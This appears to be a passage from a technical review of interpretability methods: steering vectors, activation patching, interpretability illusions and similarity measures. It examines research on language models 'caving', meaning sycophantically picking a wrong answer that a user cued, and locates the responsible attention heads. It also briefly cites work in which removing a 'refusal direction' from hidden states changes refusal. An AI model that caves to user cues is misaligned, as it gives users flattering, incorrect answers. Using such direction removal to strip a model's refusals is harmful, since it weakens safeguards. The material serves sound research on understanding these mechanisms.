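If $g$ is the gradient of the log-odds and $\Delta a_k$ is the change in attention block $k$'s output, then $g\cdot\Delta a_k$ estimates how much that block contributed to the change in log-odds. A block can add a lot to the length of the shift even when this product is close to zero. To find which later components use the shift, a researcher can add it to the input of one component at a time, keep all the others at the baseline state, and measure the change in log-odds.

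Instructions A ("The user prefers working from home") and B ("When in doubt, answer Yes") might both shift activations along the same middle-layer direction, which the same later heads turn into a higher logit for Yes. But the earlier computation would differ, because under A some heads would have to relate the user's preference to the question, which B doesn't require. The two instructions would then share a mechanism only in the second half of the computation.

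### Whether behaviour can identify a direction

Outputs alone may not single out one steering vector. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* argues this from the Jacobian $J$ that links the hidden state to the logits. If a direction $v_0$ satisfies $Jv_0 = 0$, then

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

and $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same first-order effect. Infinitely many vectors would then fit the same behaviour, so successful steering couldn't show which of them represents politeness, for example. The algebra is correct, but it concerns vectors inferred from behaviour. A measured shift comes from the hidden states themselves, so it isn't ambiguous in this way.

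How much this matters depends on whether real models have such directions. The researchers took mean shifts for five traits, including politeness and formality, from the middle layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. They added a random perpendicular vector of length one to each shift, then steered with the original and altered vectors on 100 new prompts and scored the text with classifiers. They compared the scores using Cohen's $d$, the gap between two means in standard deviations, and counted values below 0.2 as equivalent. With ten random vectors per trait, the average $d$ was about 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen.

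This is weak evidence, because the altered vector was probably almost the same as the original. Adding a perpendicular unit vector to a shift of length $L$ gives a vector whose cosine with the original is $L/\sqrt{L^2+1}$, which is 0.995 for $L = 10$. The researchers did not rescale the mean shifts or report their lengths.

Their appendix contains a fairer test, in which the perpendicular vector is as long as the steering vector. Adding it moved the next-token logits 0.54 to 1.05 times as far as adding the steering vector did, so these directions had a substantial effect. The researchers emphasise a different comparison, in which the perpendicular vector moved the logits only 0.47 to 0.73 times as far as replacing the steering vector with a random one did. But a replacement removes one vector and adds another, so if every direction had the same effect, the ratio would be $1/\sqrt{2} \approx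 0.71$ from the lengths alone.

It is also unclear how large an effect there was to preserve. The researchers state that steering shifted the traits, but in their tables they compare steered conditions only with each other. If a vector barely changes politeness, a slightly different vector will also have little effect on it.

A second experiment has the same problem. It compared each mean shift with the first principal component of the activations from the same prompts. Their cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet $d$ never exceeded 0.27. The researchers call the pair for sentiment in Llama the most striking, with a cosine of −0.54 and a $d$ of 0.19, but the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the cosine could just as well be 0.54. If they steered with the sign that gives −0.54, the component should have pushed sentiment partly the wrong way, and similar scores would suggest that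 neither vector had much effect on sentiment.

Some results did not support equivalence. On prompts similar to those used to derive the vectors, Cohen's $d$ between the original and altered vectors reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. The researchers attribute this to higher classifier variance, but $d$ is a difference in means divided by the standard deviation, so higher variance should make it smaller.

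They also estimated the size of the null space, the set of directions with no effect on the output, by counting the directions in which activations varied across 200 prompts. They found about 60 in Llama and 116 to 139 in Qwen, and treated the rest as inert. But activations from 200 prompts can vary in at most 199 directions, so this method would label at least 95% of dimensions inert in any model with Llama's width of 4,096. Adding a vector along a direction can also strongly affect the output even if activations don't normally vary in that direction.

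Finally, $J$ changes with the prompt, so a vector that never affects the output would have to lie in the null space for every prompt. The researchers assume that all prompts share the same null space, but even the direction that the final normalisation cancels differs from prompt to prompt. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found no direction in GPT-2 Small's hidden state after layer 8 that has no effect on any later component. If null spaces differ between prompts, testing more prompts does narrow down the vector.

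An approximate version of the argument is well supported. Many directions have little effect on a particular answer, so quite different vectors can work about equally well. For example, Braun and colleagues' vectors from seven prompt types were quite different but worked about equally well.

### Patches that open an unused route

A direction can also change the output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that turns an input $x$ into the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$ and computes the output $2h_2 + h_3$, which always equals $x$. Only the third entry carries the input to the output. The first also equals $x$ but has no effect on the output, and the second would affect the output if it weren't always zero.

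Now patch along the single direction $u = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which means replacing the component of one run along $u$ with its value from another:

$$h' = h + (u\cdot h_{\text{source}} - u\cdot h)\,u$$

With an input of 1 and a source input of 5, the patch changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, exactly the source's output. The patch appears completely successful even though $u$ has no component along the third entry, the only one that normally carries the number to the output. The first entry determines the size of the edit, and the edit changes the output through the second entry.

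Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. The model had to finish a sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands someone a drink. The right ending is "Mary". Earlier work had shown that the model relies partly on which name comes first. Makelov and colleagues used gradient descent to find one direction that carries this order in the activations inside the feed-forward block of layer 8, and another in the hidden state after that layer. The table shows how much patching reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

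| What they patched | Inside the feed-forward block | Hidden state after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that the next components can read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All entries | −8% | 123.6% |

For the feed-forward block, the next component is its output matrix, and for the hidden state, the next components are three later heads that copy the answer. Changing the direction inside the block makes it seem to carry the order of the names, but replacing the block's entire activation doesn't have the same effect. Researchers also found a stronger direction after replacing the block's weights with random matrices, which can't have learned anything about names.

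In further checks, the direction in the hidden state had a cosine of 0.78 with the gradient of the copying heads' attention, so it lies close to what those heads respond to. The earlier heads known to signal the order also write to it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They apply the test from the middle row of the table to the third entry of the small network, which everyone accepts as genuine. That entry also fails, keeping only 20% of its effect and giving an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

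That figure depends on a convention, because Wu and colleagues don't rescale the remaining part to length one. Patching along a direction requires this rescaling. With it, the remaining parts of both the genuine and illusory directions keep the whole effect, since the output weights of this network read only one direction. Without it, the illusory direction keeps 40%, twice as much as the genuine one. The test can't identify the genuine direction here under either convention, so the objection still applies to the small network. The objection is weaker for GPT-2, whose output matrix reads 768 of the block's 3,072 dimensions.

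Wu and colleagues also point out that the feed-forward patch changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, and they regard this as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure logits, because several components usually contribute to an answer and one alone rarely changes it. Both sides accept that the patch affects the output, so the dispute is partly about words. A claim about mechanism depends on whether the unedited model uses the route, and the results for the entire activation and for random weights suggest that it doesn't.

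Mean shifts are less prone to this problem than directions found by optimisation, because an entry that is the same under both prompts is zero in the shift. In the small network, the shift from input 1 to input 5 is (4, 0, 4), where the unused second entry is zero. The risk returns when a researcher scales a mean shift well beyond its natural length, or adds it to the activations for a question on which the prompt would have caused a different shift.

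### One mean for several processes

An average shift can combine different processes. Suppose an instruction shifts the hidden state by (4, 0) on half of the questions and by (0, 4) on the other half, and each entry affects the answer through a separate route. The mean shift is (2, 2), which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each of the two shifts but equals neither. If each route responds only to values above 3, the instruction changes every answer but adding the mean shift changes none. If the threshold is 1, adding the mean shift activates both routes at once, which the instruction never does.

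Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a more general version of this argument in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*. They treat the difference between two hidden states as a weighted sum of overlapping concept directions. If there are more concepts than dimensions, many sets of weights give the same difference. In two dimensions, for example, the shift (1, 1) could be the sum of the concepts (1, 0) and (0, 1), or a single concept along the diagonal.

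They use this to explain why two closely aligned steering vectors can affect the same text differently. Each vector deviates a little from the ideal direction for that text, and the deviation may favour the target concept or its competitors. In their theory, the difference between hidden states shows how large the deviation is but not whether it helps. This limit applies to someone who has only the difference vector. Someone who also has the model's weights can compute the gradient of the log-odds, which gives a first-order estimate of whether a deviation helps.

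Curved structures cause another problem. Let $h_1$ to $h_7$ be the average hidden states for the days of the week. The shifts for "one day later" are $h_2 - h_1$, $h_3 - h_2$ and so on, up to $h_1 - h_7$. These add up to zero whatever the seven states are, so the average shift over the whole week is zero even though models can perform the operation. Yao and colleagues mention days and months as a case in which the computation uses a two-dimensional structure and no single direction is enough.

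### Cue-following, from a vector to attention heads

Evidence on vectors, cosines and attention heads is available for one behaviour, which Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) call caving in *Many Biases, One Circuit*. A model caves when a multiple-choice question includes a cue towards a wrong option and the model picks that option. The cues they studied were a stated opinion such as "I think the answer is B," a fake earlier answer by the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, and a worked example with the wrong label.

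In the steering tests, the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B model picked the cued option on 18% of prompts in chat format. A version with supervised fine-tuning as an assistant picked it on 78%. To see whether a single vector could replace the fine-tuning, Gupta and colleagues computed mean differences at the last token, using prompts without any cue:

- **Fine-tuning, multiple choice:** the fine-tuned model's hidden state minus the pretrained model's, on multiple-choice questions.
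- **Fine-tuning, other prompts:** the same difference on generic prompts that aren't multiple-choice.
- **Dialogue turns:** the pretrained model's hidden state with eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question, minus its state without them.

Of the three differences, only the one from dialogue turns is an activation shift as defined here, because the other two compare different sets of weights. The researchers added the vectors to the pretrained model at layer 12 or 14. They tested the vectors on 120 held-out items, although 45 of these shared a question with an item used to build the vectors.

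| Vector added | Cosine with the fine-tuning vector for multiple choice | Cued option chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18% |
| Random direction | – | 17–18% |
| Fine-tuning, multiple choice | 1 | 87–88% |
| Dialogue turns | 0.64 and 0.72 | 53–62% |
| Fine-tuning, other prompts | 0.70 and 0.68 | 28% |

The vectors in the last two rows have about the same cosine similarity to the vector that reproduced caving, yet one raised the caving rate by 35 to 44 percentage points and the other by 10. Gupta and colleagues conclude that cosine similarity alone is weak evidence of a vector's effect. Part of the gap may come from differences in vector length, which they matched only for the random direction.

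The match with fine-tuning is also incomplete. The vector reproduced how often the fine-tuned model follows a cue, but without a cue, the steered model answered 40% of the questions correctly, compared with 79% for the fine-tuned model.

The vector also cannot be the whole mechanism. It was derived from prompts without a cue, so it contains no information about which option a user will name. The steered model still picked the named option, so some other part of the computation must carry that option to the answer. The vector acts more like a switch that makes the model respond to cues in this format.

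To locate the route, Gupta and colleagues replaced the outputs of attention heads at the last token with their outputs from the same question without the cue. In three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, patching eight heads reversed 69% to 92% of the answers that the cues had changed, while patching random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. In the two models tested, patching heads selected without using one type of cue still reversed 60% to 98% of the changes that this type caused. This is good evidence that the four cues share much of their route, at least in multiple choice.

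Two of the vectors imitate changes caused by dialogue and by fine-tuning, and the same heads mattered after the dialogue or fine-tuning itself. When eight dialogue turns made the pretrained Llama model cave, patching six heads undid 53% of the changed answers. Three of the six attended mostly to the letter of the named option, and patching them alone undid only 2%. Patching the other three, which attended mostly elsewhere, undid 48%, so attention to the relevant word was a poor guide to which heads mattered. After fine-tuning on only 200 generic examples, patching the eight heads found in the instruction-tuned model undid 54% to 73% of the changed answers.

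Gupta and colleagues don't report patching the six heads while the added vector was active, so they haven't shown that the vector acts through those heads. This route is plausible because the vector enters at layer 12 or 14 and the heads lie in layers 15 to 20. A direct test would be to add the vector, patch the heads and count how many answers return to the correct option.

The steps within the route are also uncertain. In a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, patching three early heads that attend to the letter reversed 17 of 76 changed answers. When three later heads were held at the outputs they had with the cue present, the same patch reversed only 1, so the effect passed through the later heads. But patching three random heads from the same layers reversed 10, which fell to 3 with the later heads held fixed. The later heads therefore pass on effects from many sources, not just from the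 heads that attend to the letter.

The heads have much less effect outside multiple choice. On open-ended questions, patching them reversed 16% of changed answers in the small Gemma model and 7% in Llama, where the best random set reversed 5%. Calling them "the circuit for sycophancy" would therefore be too broad.

### Similarity and causal links

Gupta and colleagues compared only a few vectors. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) compared cosines with causal effects on a much larger scale in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that express a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary.

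One study examined a single layer of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model and looked for sets of three features: one in the hidden state before the layer, one that the feed-forward block adds, and a target feature after the layer. The researchers removed the added feature and counted the link as strong if the target changed by at least two of its standard deviations. Of about 263,000 sets, 38,125 had a strong link. In 88.0% of these, the target had a cosine below 0.7 with both other features. In 62.1%, both cosines were below 0.4.

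When the added feature and the target had a cosine of at least 0.7, 70.2% of the sets had a strong link, compared with 14.5% overall. High similarity was thus a useful sign of a direct link, but a lack of similarity was little evidence against one. One reason is that a layer can respond to a combination of two features, neither of which resembles the result.

Droste and colleagues describe their results as preliminary, and a partial check on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model gave a weaker result. In that model, they tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked sets, and 53.6% of the strong links had both cosines below 0.7. Their cosines compare features around one layer, not the shifts that two prompts cause, so the percentages don't apply to prompt comparisons.

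Similar representations may also differ in how much the output depends on them. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, studied a 781-million-parameter model with four parallel residual streams. They set two streams to zero at a given layer, restored one, and measured how much of the damage to the predictions this repaired. For one pair that centred kernel alignment rated as highly similar, restoring one stream repaired 82% on average and restoring the other repaired 67%. For another similar pair, the figures were 81% and 75%. The similarity score didn't reveal that the streams in the first pair weren't interchangeable. Setting streams to zero takes the model outside its normal range, so the exact percentages may not apply to ordinary runs.

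### When two representations count as the same

A researcher has to decide which differences to ignore before claiming that two prompts or models share a representation. Yao and colleagues propose stating which changes of coordinates would leave the claim true. The table applies their classification to quantities used to compare shifts.

| Change of coordinates | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map | The number of independent directions in a set of shifts, and whether one set of directions contains another |
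| Rotation and uniform rescaling | All of the above, plus cosines and the participation ratio |
| Rotation only | All of the above, plus lengths, distances and the size of an intervention |

As at the last layer, changing the coordinates of the activations and adjusting the weights to match can change the cosine between two shifts without changing the model's output. That eight heads reverse 70% of the changed answers is therefore a more robust claim about a model than that two shifts have a cosine of 0.7.

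Where a shift is measured also matters. If we multiply all queries in an attention head by an invertible matrix $\Lambda$ and all keys by $\Lambda^{-\top}$, the attention scores and the residual stream stay the same, but the cosine between two queries can change. Position encodings in current models limit the choice of $\Lambda$ but do not eliminate it. It is therefore better to compare shifts in the residual stream, and to compare attention scores when the question is about a particular head.

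Experiments on a single vector can support two different claims. In a 2024 study of refusal discussed by Yao and colleagues, Arditi and colleagues added a mean-difference vector, at its measured length, to the hidden states and, separately, removed their component along it. Both interventions changed refusal as intended. The addition shows that a shift of a certain size is enough to cause refusal. The removal, which doesn't depend on the vector's length, shows that refusal needs something along that direction. Describing both results as evidence for one "refusal direction" treats the two claims as the same.

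### Evidence for each claim

The three claims about a pair of prompts need different evidence, and each has results that would count against it.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Results that count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The shifts are aligned | A cosine at a stated layer and position, from separate questions and baselines, that is well above the values for unrelated sentences and about as high as the cosine between two independent estimates of the same shift | Unrelated added sentences reach the same cosine |
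| A shift accounts for the output change | On new questions, adding the shift at its natural length recovers most of the effect, removing it loses much of the effect, and control vectors do little | The shift works only when amplified, or random vectors of the same length do as well |
| The prompts use the same mechanism | Components selected under one prompt carry the effect of the other, in both directions and on new questions, and their outputs are interchangeable | The components explain only their own prompt, or exchanging their outputs changes the answer |

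If removing a shift at one position has little effect, the researcher should also remove it at the other positions before rejecting the second claim.

Researchers can test whether two instructions share a mechanism by measuring how well the components selected under one explain the effect of the other. Suppose the eight best heads for each instruction, A and B, undo 70% of that instruction's effect on new questions. If A's heads undo 65% of B's effect, they do 93% as well as B's own heads. If they undo 20% while random heads undo 5%, the two instructions share something, but most of B's effect depends on other components. The researcher should also test B's heads on A's effect.

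The same heads can still carry different information under the two instructions, so the last step is to exchange the heads' outputs between runs. When the model is asked whether the office is better than home, A should lower the log-odds of Yes and B should raise them. If patching the heads' outputs under B into the run under A raises the log-odds, the heads carry different information under the two instructions. If the log-odds barely change, either the heads carry the same information under both or they don't affect this answer. Patching in their baseline outputs distinguishes these cases, because it changes the answer only if the heads affect it.
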